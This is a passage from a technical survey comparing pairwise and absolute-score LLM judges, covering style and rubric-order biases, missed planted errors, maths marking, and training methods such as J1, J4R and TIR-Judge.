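A scoring judge that ignores a confident tone may also ignore a better argument. The clearest evidence comes from Landesberg's test of GPT-5 in both formats on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs (about 4,190), although one answer was better according to the reference scores in 3,662 of these. When GPT-5 compared those 3,662 pairs directly, it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the difference was small to 94.1% where it was large.

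So the same model could detect a difference between the answers in most of these ties. In the study by Tripathi and colleagues, the tied answers differed mostly in irrelevant ways, because the researchers had built the pairs that way. Both results can be true of the same judge. Which one matters more in practice depends on how often two answers differ in substance rather than only in style, which varies with the task.

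The same trade-off appears within comparison. Zhao and colleagues gave their judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore source labels and similar decoration. The judges stopped choosing worse answers for their decoration, but they also often missed real differences. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 71.5% correct choices and DeepSeek V4-Flash to 79.0% on pairs where one answer left out a step of the reasoning. They called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties and was intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 2%. All three judges still got at least 93% right when one answer was simply wrong, so a check on obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

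A two-step method avoided most of this loss. The judge first turned each answer into a neutral record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, then compared the records. With this method, the three judges above chose the better answer in at least 97% of cases. However, the first step already does part of the judging, since it notes what is missing, and the whole procedure cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. Like the results for PrePair, the method Jeong and colleagues tested on the LLMBar pairs, these results suggest that a judge can be less easily distracted when comparing answers if it examines their substance first.

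### Judges that explain their verdicts

Nobody has repeated the flip test on Prometheus 2 or a similar text judge. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its judges assess recorded speech. Two of them, UniSRM and SQ-LLM, were trained to assess speech quality, give reasons, and work in both formats. Two Gemini models also gave reasons in both formats, and two other judges worked in only one format.

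When the researchers made a clip six decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five pairwise judges favoured it. It won 57.8% of comparisons on average, with ties counted as half. SQ-LLM gave the louder and quieter clips identical scores, while UniSRM scored the louder one slightly higher. Clips with fuller wording but the same meaning won 70.7% of the pairwise judges' comparisons and 54.7% of people's, while the scoring judges showed no consistent preference.

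These results agree with those of Tripathi and colleagues, although the effect of loudness is small and people showed it too. But four of the five scoring judges changed their scores significantly when the speaker sounded happy, sad or angry, so scoring does not protect against all effects of style.

The written reasons didn't help detect the problem. UniSRM's explanations never mentioned loudness, even though loudness had affected its verdicts. Most explanations used the same few words, such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whatever the researchers had changed. The feedback would have misled a reader trying to find out why a clip had won.

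The judges in the flip test are also old now. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used pairwise comparisons to test for bias in eight models that return only probabilities and seven general models that write a short explanation before choosing. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical probability-only model from 99% to 42%. The better answer in this test was clearer than the other but no more correct, so the emotional rewrite may have removed part of its advantage. Style counted against an answer here, which the one-directional flip test couldn't have detected.

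The five general models from 2026 were less biased than the probability-only models, so the 35% figure may be too high for current judges that write an explanation before their verdict. The explanation isn't necessarily the reason, though. The models also differed in training, and Jeong and colleagues found that an ordinary explanation often made comparison worse on polished but wrong answers. Lukassen and colleagues included two controls that the flip test lacked. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice, and they added a neutral note to some answers to measure the effect of adding any text.

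One large study seems to contradict the result for prolixity. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general models on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the difference in length between answers and the judges' choices. The correlation was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, although that model had flipped 39% of its choices after a wordier rewrite.

The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used existing answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation across those pairs can't isolate the effect of wordiness. The prolixity test changed more than length, because its rewriting prompt also asked for dense, scholarly language and advanced vocabulary. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested deliberately expanded answers, Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer version, Claude slightly favoured the shorter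 one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. An average over many judges can therefore hide biases in opposite directions.

### Contradictions among three answers

If a judge's choice can depend on any difference between two responses, it may depend on a different one in each pair. The choices can then form a cycle. For example, A might beat B because it is more accurate, B might beat C because it sounds more confident, and C might beat A because it is shorter.

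Tripathi and colleagues looked for such violations in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several answers to each prompt. They counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, which may include ties between A and C. When the criterion was instruction following, the rates were 8.5% for the Llama 3 8B judge and 6.0% for the 70B judge, only about two percentage points below each judge's overall rate.

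*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports the idea that small differences are the cause. GPT-4-Turbo's choices generally became less transitive as the models it compared got closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were less transitive throughout, perhaps because it couldn't detect the differences. Rewording the prompt doesn't seem to solve the problem, since earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and gained little, according to *ELSPR* (2025).

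A third answer can also change the judge's preference between the first two. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 judges rank A and B together with either C or D. Swapping C for D reversed their ranking of A and B in 10.5% of samples for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When the third answer came first in the prompt, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Ordinary pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge sees only two answers. Scoring each answer alone avoids it too, although the order of the rubric items can still influence the score.

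## Errors of absolute scoring: rubric order and missed mistakes

A judge that reads descriptions of the scores 1 to 5 and picks the one that fits is answering a multiple-choice question with five options. Scoring with a rubric therefore still involves choosing between options, which some researchers try to avoid by having judges assess one answer at a time. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) gives this as a reason, because comparison is a multiple-choice problem that may obscure how well the judge can judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the options in a rubric affects the score.

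### Ten orders of the same rubric

Position bias is hard to see in an ordinary rubric. If a judge usually picks the fourth option, it may have a preference for the fourth position, or most of the answers may deserve a 4. Xu and colleagues separated the two by showing the judge every answer ten times, with the score descriptions in a different order each time:

- forward: 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234
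- reverse: 54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432

Across the ten rubric orders, each score appears twice in each position. If an answer deserves a 4, an unbiased judge picks the 4 all ten times, so it picks each position twice, or 20% of the time. The same is true for any other score, so a consistent departure from 20% must come from position.

The judges were six open-weight general models. They used a prompt in the Prometheus format and wrote feedback before each score. The table shows how often they picked the first-listed and last-listed options on HANNA, a set of short stories, and SummEval, a set of news summaries.

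| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option in the rubric almost three times as often as the first. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, and GPT-OSS-120B picked the two almost equally often. Since the direction of the bias depends on the model, no single rubric order suits every judge.

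No prompt change removed the bias. The most effective one, adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale, reduced it by a third. Asking the judge to check step by step reduced it by 8%, and telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased the bias by 21%.

A longer scale, the usual remedy for ties, can make this bias worse. Xu and colleagues measured the bias from 0 to 1, adjusting for the number of options. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.114 with five scores to 0.220 with nine. However, they tested nine scores only on HANNA and SummEval, where this judge was already more biased with five. Their published figures for those two datasets alone give about 0.15 with five scores, so the increase on the same data is smaller. Five of the six judges were more biased with nine scores.

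The order of the criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria without feedback, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A developer can avoid this by asking about each criterion in a separate prompt, but this costs more.

### Why a few random orders are enough

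Xu and colleagues also tested whether removing the bias brings a judge's scores closer to human ratings. Each judge scored every story and summary ten times in the balanced orders, ten in random orders and ten in the normal order. Compared with the normal order, averaging over the balanced orders significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.018 to 0.083. The other four showed no clear difference. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

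Three balanced rubric orders produced 70% of the improvement from ten, and five produced 87%. Repeating the normal order ten times produced only 8%, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same score each time.

A simple model explains these figures. Suppose each order adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to the score. The average over $K$ orders then has an error variance of

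$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Averaging over three rubric orders removes two thirds of the error variance, averaging over five removes 80%, and averaging over ten removes 90%. If the gain in correlation is roughly proportional to the variance removed, three orders should give 74% of the gain from ten, and five should give 89%. Both are close to the measured figures, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from averaging out errors and that exact balance adds little.

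The comparison with the normal order doesn't isolate the effect of position bias. The ten scores from the normal order are nearly identical, so averaging them has almost no effect, while the other two methods gain from averaging as well as from the new positions.

Removing the bias doesn't always improve agreement with people, partly because correlation ignores any bias that shifts every score by the same amount. Xu and colleagues add that the judge's other biases remain and that human ratings are biased too. They conclude that reordering helps only strongly biased judges, but their results only loosely support this. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B had by far the strongest bias but gained only 0.027, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much milder bias on HANNA and gained 0.076.

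The choice of the best answer was less stable than the correlations. On prompts with four candidate answers, averaging scores over ten rubric orders gave a different top answer from the normal order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. The rubric's order would therefore often affect which answer a developer picks or rewards a model for. Some of these changes may be broken ties, though, since averaging can separate two answers that both get a 4 in the normal order.

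The earlier *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) recommends against shuffling the rubric, because shuffling lowered accuracy for most of the five judges tested. This seems to contradict the advice of Xu and colleagues, but that study scored each answer with the rubric in only one shuffled order, while Xu and colleagues averaged scores over several orders. A single random order adds an error, and averaging over several removes much of it.

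Li and colleagues found that reversing or shuffling the rubric changed between 19% and 46% of scores, though not always for the worse. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores on the two human-rated datasets and slightly improved its agreement with human raters.

Some scores also change when the prompt stays the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this noise separately from the effect of reversing the scale. They made 1 mean excellent and 5 mean poor, then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. Gemma-4-31B repeated its score for 97.7% of summaries when the prompt was unchanged, but for only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%.

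Reversing the scale caused more changes than repetition alone in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset, and the difference was clear in 25. Averaging the scores from both directions usually improved accuracy slightly, partly because it broke ties.

### Planted errors that judges missed

Judges can also overlook mistakes in an answer, which reordering the rubric can't fix. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues planted mistakes in good answers and counted how often judges missed them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and then made flawed versions, each with a specific kind of error, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or replacing the formula for a circle's area with the one for its circumference. Graduate students checked that each flawed version deserved a lower score. The final set had 1,884 flawed answers and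 516 with harmless changes, such as a paraphrase.

A scoring judge missed an error if it gave the flawed answer at least as high a score as the original. A comparing judge saw both answers in both orders, and missed the error unless it preferred the original both times. The table shows the percentage of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed as a judge, except in the last column, which shows how often it treated a harmless change as making no difference. Higher is better in that column.

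| Format and prompt | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, no explanation | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| Scoring, with explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Scoring, explanation, criterion and rubric | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 97 |
| Comparison, no explanation | 73 | 52 | 83 | 36 | 93 |
| Comparison, with explanation | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 74 |
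| Comparison, explanation, criterion and rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |

With the best prompt for each format, GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% of the errors in scoring and 50% in comparison, averaged over the four groups. The test was stricter for comparison because the model had to be right in both orders of the pair.

The last column suggests that scoring appears worse with the rubric because the judge hardly reacted to any change. It missed 86% of the writing errors and ignored 97% of the harmless changes. Without the rubric, it caught more errors but also changed its score after 29% of the harmless changes, so it probably caught some errors by luck. The rubric prompt also used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to penalise one mistake. Extending the scale to 5 helped only slightly.

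Comparison had a more consistent advantage on factual errors. With the best prompt for each format, all three judges missed a smaller share of these errors with comparison than with scoring. The difference was 12 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo, 15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26 for Llama 3 70B. The reason is probably that two answers with different dates let the judge see which fact to check. A judge can check reasoning without a second answer by redoing the calculation, and GPT-4-Turbo did better on reasoning errors with scoring.

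When pairwise comparison failed, the judge rarely preferred the flawed answer in both presentation orders. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4-Turbo did so in only 2 of 483 pairs where one answer had a factual error. In most of the other misses, it called the two answers equally good or changed its verdict when their order changed. But it preferred the flawed answer in 65 of the 81 pairs where that answer made a false assumption about the instruction.

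Scoring with the explanation prompt missed 904 errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the judge's explanations for these cases and found that about 15% mentioned a mistake, even though the judge hadn't lowered the score. Jeong and colleagues found the same problem in pairwise comparison, where judges described an answer's faults and then chose it anyway.

GPT-4-Turbo did considerably better at scoring when it was given the original answer as a reference. In this version of the test, it missed an error if it gave the flawed answer full marks. It gave full marks to 21% of flawed answers overall and to 63% of answers with harmless changes. A reference brings back some of the benefit of comparison because the judge can check the answer against it.

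Prometheus 2, which learned to score with a reference answer, did much worse in this test. With task-specific rubrics, it gave full marks to 44% of flawed answers and only 38% of answers with harmless changes. The two groups contain different mixes of tasks, but a judge that could spot the planted errors should have given the harmless group full marks much more often.

GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current judges. In the more recent *PersEvalBench*, which also used planted errors, pairwise comparison had a clearer advantage over absolute scoring.

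### Marking real students' mathematics

Planted errors are also neater than the mistakes people make. *RealMath-Eval* tested four judges on 224 answers from real high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. The judges received a reference solution with marks for each step, reasoned through the student's work and then scored it.

| Judge | Same score as the expert | Wrong by two points or more |
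|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

The marking scheme wasn't the main problem. A second person marked 50 of the answers and gave the same score as the first in 82% of cases, and the two scores never differed by two points or more.

The judges did better on 224 answers to the same problems written by language models playing students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 67.6% of these answers, compared with 37.7% of those by real students. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2, which matched the expert on 37.4% of the machine-written answers and 25.9% of the real ones. Part of the difference could come from the mix of scores, since a flawless answer is easier to mark than a half-right one. Even so, a developer who tests a judge only on machine-written answers may overestimate how well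 it would mark students' work.

The study examined 64 answers that Gemini 3 Pro mis-scored by at least two points. In 26 of them, the judge and the expert disagreed about how serious an error was, often because the judge gave partial credit for reasoning the answer didn't contain. In another 20, the judge tended to overlook gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

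Simple remedies didn't work. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to verify the solution before marking it raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. When 72 badly marked answers were rewritten in a standard style, the marks for 89% of them were still off by two points or more, so untidy presentation wasn't the main cause. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark less than 40% of the time, even when shown two marked answers to the same problem as examples.

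### Which of these faults comparison avoids

A judge that compares two answers doesn't pick from a list of scores, so it avoids the effects of rubric order and a reversed scale. It can instead have position bias between the answers, but two answers have only two possible orders, while balancing five scores exactly took ten orders. The order of several criteria in one prompt could also affect comparison, though Xu and colleagues tested this only for scoring.

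Comparison also cancels the error when a judge overrates both answers equally. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, four small open models rated search passages from 0 to 3. They scored 45% to 67% of passages higher than people did, and 5% to 12% lower. When the models compared two passages, they chose the less relevant one, whichever was shown first, in only 4% to 10% of pairs.

But comparison doesn't help much if the judge can't distinguish the two options. The prompt in that study required the models to choose a passage, and they often picked a different one when the order changed. This happened in nearly a third of pairs even when one passage was among the most relevant and the other was irrelevant. In about three quarters of the pairs where the choice changed, the models assigned more than 95% probability to their choice in both orders.

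*RealMath-Eval* didn't test comparison. If a judge gave every student too much partial credit, comparing their answers would still rank them correctly. However, seeing a second student's answer may not help a judge follow an unusual argument in the first. Comparison also doesn't produce a mark for each student, which a teacher would still need.

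## J1: training both kinds of judge on the same preference pairs

J1, a family of judges that Meta released in 2025, allows a cleaner comparison of the two formats than most earlier tests. Whitehouse and colleagues trained scoring judges and comparing judges on the same 22,000 pairs of answers, and both kinds reason in writing before giving a verdict. The comparing judges were more accurate when they saw each pair in only one order, but the scoring judges were more accurate when a comparison counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. When ties received half credit, the two formats were almost equally accurate.

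### Making pairs without human labels

Of the 22,000 prompts, 17,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each maths problem, the rejected answer is a model's response with the wrong result.

Chat prompts have no answer key, so a language model wrote a new prompt closely related to the original but asking for something different. It then wrote a good answer to the new prompt, and this became the rejected answer to the original. In one example, the original puzzle says that a table is to the right of a bag and to the left of a box, and that the bag is to the right of the box. No arrangement fits, and the preferred answer says so. The altered puzzle reverses two of these relations, which makes an arrangement possible. The rejected answer explains why it is possible, so it is wrong for the original puzzle.

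Zeng and colleagues built the GPTInst pairs in LLMBar, on which Prometheus 2 did badly, in almost the same way. J1 does much better on pairs of this kind. In RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, J1 8B got 80.3% right, compared with 46.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it started from. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same kind of pairs with DPO, reached 84.0% at the same size, so the gain probably comes from the data rather than from reinforcement learning. This somewhat supports the idea that Prometheus 2 failed because its training answers nearly always addressed the instruction. But the test closely resembles J1's training data, so it doesn't show how J1 handles other kinds of polished but wrong answers.

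### Reasoning without a teacher

Prometheus 2 learned to write feedback by reproducing GPT-4's. J1 has no feedback to copy during training. Instead, it writes five assessments of each prompt, and GRPO makes the ones that end in the right verdict more likely. According to Singh and colleagues, the main difference between the two approaches is that imitation needs explanations from a teacher model, while reinforcement learning needs only the correct verdicts.

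In one example, J1 judges two answers to a problem that asks for the total of the sums of all two-element subsets of the numbers 1 to 6. J1 works out that each number appears in five subsets and that the numbers add up to 21, so the total is 105. It then checks both answers against this result. Prometheus 2 usually received a reference answer in its prompt and did much worse without one. J1 can write its own reference answer, though a mistake in it could lead to a wrong verdict.

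The reward depends only on the verdict. As *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, every word in the assessment gets the same credit, so nothing directly teaches the judge how to choose and weigh its criteria. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

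J1 outperformed EvalPlanner on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of answers to maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, where one answer in each pair is verifiably right. The 8B version of J1 scored 59.2% and EvalPlanner's scored 52.8%. At 70B, J1 scored 72.9% and EvalPlanner scored 70.2%. On RewardBench, the 70B EvalPlanner scored slightly higher than J1, with 93.8% to 93.3%.

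### Four output designs

Whitehouse and colleagues tried four designs, all of which begin with written reasoning:

- **Verdict only.** The judge reads both answers and names the better one.
- **Two scores.** It reads both answers and scores each from 0 to 10. The higher score wins.
- **Scores plus verdict.** It scores both answers and then names the better one. Only the named answer affects the reward.
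- **One score.** It reads one answer alone and scores it from 0 to 10.

The three designs that show the judge both answers did about equally well. The 8B judges averaged 61.8% across five benchmarks when they gave only a verdict, 61.3% when they gave two scores, and 59.7% when they gave scores and a verdict. Most of the shortfall in the last design comes from a benchmark with only 205 pairs. Scores, which can have one decimal place, show how much better one answer is, so a developer may prefer the two-score design even if it is no more accurate.

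### Learning scores from choices

The single-score design is an example of absolute scoring, yet its training data contains no scores. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two separate prompts, and the judge scores each answer without seeing the other. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $s$ the judge's score, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x, y^+) > s(x, y^-) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

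The prompt encourages the judge to describe an ideal answer and then compare the real one with it, which partly makes up for the lack of a second answer.

Take answers A and B to the question about the blue sky, and suppose the label prefers A. The judge scores each answer five times, and we match the scores in order:

| Attempt | Score for A | Score for B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
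| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO therefore gives the successful attempts a value of +0.82 and the failed ones −1.22. Over many pairs, the judge learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer labeled as better.

This signal is noisy. Answer A gets a 7 in both attempts 2 and 5, but training discourages one of these assessments and encourages the other only because B's score differed. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a later method for learning scores from pairs, instead compares each score with the other answer's average. B's average is 6.2, so both 7s for A count as successes and only the 6 counts as a failure.

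The reward also doesn't define what a particular score means. Scores of 9 and 3 earn the same reward as 7.1 and 7.0, or 2 and 1. A judge could learn to order the answers to each prompt perfectly while scoring too high on one prompt and too low on another. Such a score is less informative than a rubric-based one about whether an answer meets a standard.

### Rewarding the judge for being right in both orders

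The basic reward gives a pairwise judge 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets the same average reward as one that guesses. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward, which trains for position-consistent accuracy by giving 1 only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders.

The table shows the effect on the 8B judge, as percentages of the pairs in PPE Correctness. The column for one order averages the results from the two possible orders.

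| Training | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Training on both orders barely changed consistency on this benchmark. Adding the consistency reward made the judge more consistent but not more accurate. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, while the share it got wrong in both orders, calculated from the published accuracies, rose by 5.8 points, from 21.5% to 27.3%. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the judge with the consistency reward still got 52.3% right in one order and 64.6% in the other.

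*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how GRPO groups the judge's attempts. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair of answers as separate prompts, each with its own group of attempts. If a judge always picks the first answer, all attempts in one group earn 1 and all attempts in the other earn 0. Each attempt's reward then equals its group's average, so the judge learns nothing from the pair. J1's consistency reward has the same problem here, because every attempt earns 0.

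J4R also combines the attempts from both orders into one group. The combined average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right verdicts get +1 and wrong ones get −1, and training discourages picking the first answer when it is worse. J4R adds these values to the usual ones for each order. The resulting 7B judge, trained on 10,000 pairs, beat the next best judge of up to 14B parameters by 13% on JudgeBench.

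### Which format won

The next table compares the larger J1 judges on PPE Correctness. The MultiTask judge is one model trained on both formats together, using the two-score design for pairs. The Llama 70B and Qwen 32B rows each compare two separately trained judges. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Comparison, one order | Comparison, right in both orders | Comparison, verdict changed | Scoring, right | Scoring, tied |
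|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.4 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 32B MultiTask | 76.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

Whether scoring or comparison does better depends on the metric. If a comparison counts as correct only when the judge picks the better response in both orders, scoring leads by about four points for every judge. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, comparison leads by five to eight points.

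Each metric favors a different format. Position-consistent accuracy favors scoring, because a judge that assigned random scores to one decimal place would be right almost half the time, while a judge that compared at random would be right only a quarter of the time. Accuracy in one order favors comparison, because a scoring judge gets no credit for a tie.

Giving ties half credit removes most of this unfairness. Scoring then reaches 71.9% for Llama 70B, 75.8% for Qwen 32B and 75.9% for the MultiTask judge. It trails pairwise comparison run in one order by 0.7 points for Llama 70B and 0.6 for MultiTask, and leads it by 1.4 for Qwen 32B.

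The effect of the metric is clearest for the 8B judges. The scoring judge was right on 53.8% of pairs, while the comparing judge was right in both orders on only 39.1%. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give half credit for ties in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* and list the 8B scoring judge at 58.5%, almost the same as the comparing judge's 58.8% in one order. The increase from 53.8% to 58.5% implies that the scoring judge tied on about 9% of pairs.

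The MultiTask judge was more accurate than the separately trained Qwen judges in both formats. Joint training helped here, although it had hurt scoring in Prometheus 2. J1's two tasks share labels and both end in scores, which may reduce the conflict between them. The MultiTask judge was also trained on the pairs in both formats, so part of its advantage may come from extra training.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also reports a gain from joint training. Adding pairs built from a scoring judge's own training items raised its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, by 2.5 points to 90.4. The paper conjectures that joint training beats merging when the pairs come from the scored items. But this condition isn't sufficient, because Prometheus 2's pairs also came from its scored answers, and merging worked better there.

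### Is a changed verdict as bad as a tie?

Whitehouse and colleagues report changed verdicts and ties in the same column of their results. If a developer runs every comparison in both orders and discards the verdicts that disagree, the two are equivalent, since both leave the pair undecided after two calls to the judge. Both are also failures in PPE Correctness, where one answer in each pair is always better.

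If a developer shows the judge the answers in only one order, a verdict that would change if they were swapped is worse than a tie, because the developer can't detect it. The judge names a winner, but the position of the answers may have decided it. If the developer always lists the same system first, these errors won't cancel out over many prompts. A developer who sees a tie can collect more scores, run a comparison or leave the pair undecided. Xu, Zhou and colleagues go further and interpret changed verdicts as a sign that the judge is guessing.

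Scoring leaves fewer pairs undecided than comparing in both orders, but it also picks the wrong response more often, with no tie to flag the error. The MultiTask judge's comparisons were right in both orders on 67.0% of pairs, right in only one on 19.0%, and wrong in both on 14.0%. Its scores were right on 70.6%, tied on 10.5% and wrong on 18.9%. The same is true of the other two judges, though the difference in errors is small for Qwen 32B (17.7% wrong by scoring and 16.4% by comparison in both orders). A developer who can leave doubtful pairs undecided would do better to compare in both orders.

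 (The 19.0% follows from the published accuracies. The published share of changed verdicts is slightly lower, at 17.0%, perhaps because equal scores in one order don't count as a changed verdict.)

### Averaging many verdicts

Repetition helps scoring much more than comparison. On PPE Correctness, the Llama 70B scoring judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8% when Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores for each answer. A majority vote over 32 comparisons raised the comparing judge's accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7%. With half credit for ties, the scoring judge would have reached 71.9% without averaging, so about three points of its gain reflect better judgement and the rest comes from breaking ties. Averaging also took twice as many calls as voting, because each answer in a pair needs its own 32 scores.

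The result was different on 10,200 pairs labelled with human preferences, where often neither answer is simply wrong. The 70B scoring judge reached just 50.6% with one score per answer and 65.1% when it averaged 32 scores per answer, or 64 per pair. The pairwise judge did slightly better, at about 66.3%, with only one verdict per pair.

### TIR-Judge and other later judges

TIR-Judge, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, uses J1's method of learning scores from pairs and can also write and run Python code while it reasons. They trained it on about 26,000 pairs to score one answer, compare two or pick the best from a list. A right verdict earns the full reward only if the output has the correct format, any code runs without errors, and the model runs code no more than three times. Otherwise it earns a tenth of that.

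Code helps with instructions that a program can check. One prompt requires a letter entirely in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B, found that only A was entirely in capitals, and chose A. The untrained Qwen3-8B, working without code, counted 23 in A and 20 in B, wrote that 20 was more than 23, and chose B.

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. TIR-Judge-Zero learned without any examples from a teacher model.

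| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, scoring | Qwen3-8B, comparison | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, scoring | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 55.9 | 61.3 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 54.9 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 69.3 | 77.9 | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 64.9 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 72.0 |

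Training raised the average by about six points in each format and left pairwise comparison almost six points ahead of absolute scoring. Comparison also scored higher on all six benchmarks for the other three versions of TIR-Judge. Ties got half credit, so the way they were counted doesn't explain this lead.

These results are less favourable to scoring than J1's, even on PPE Correctness, where the J1 formats performed almost equally well. The reason is unclear because the base models, training data and use of code all differ. Access to code alone doesn't explain TIR-Judge's improvement, because giving the untrained Qwen3-8B the same tool lowered its scoring accuracy on PPE Correctness from 61.1% to 56.7%.

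TIR-Judge also adds to the evidence that a judge can learn to reason without imitating a teacher. On PPE Correctness, the 4B version trained without a teacher reached 76.3% in pairwise comparison and 69.8% in absolute scoring. The 4B version that first learned from Gemini 2.5 Flash's assessments reached 71.3% and 65.9%. At 8B, the version trained without a teacher was 2.7 points higher in pairwise comparison and 0.7 points lower in absolute scoring.

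*FairJudge* (2026) links the two formats in the opposite direction from J1. It starts with known scores for two answers and rewards the judge if its choice between them agrees with those scores. *MENLO* (2025), which trained judges to assess how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, adopted J1's practice of showing each pair in both orders. In tests before training, judges did substantially better when they judged two answers together, so *MENLO* trained them to grade answers on a five-point scale with both in view.

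## IRPM: absolute scores as the reward in reinforcement learning

A judge that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning has to assess every answer the model writes during training, so it needs to be fast as well as accurate. Song, Xie and colleagues argue in *IRPM* (ICML, 2026) that the need for speed favours absolute scoring. Their judge learns from pairs of answers but scores each answer separately. On benchmarks it did almost as well as a pairwise judge trained on the same data, and a model trained on its scores beat one trained with RRM, a published pairwise judge. Other teams have had better results with pairwise rewards, mostly on tasks without an answer key, such as writing and travel planning.

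### The cost of comparing every pair

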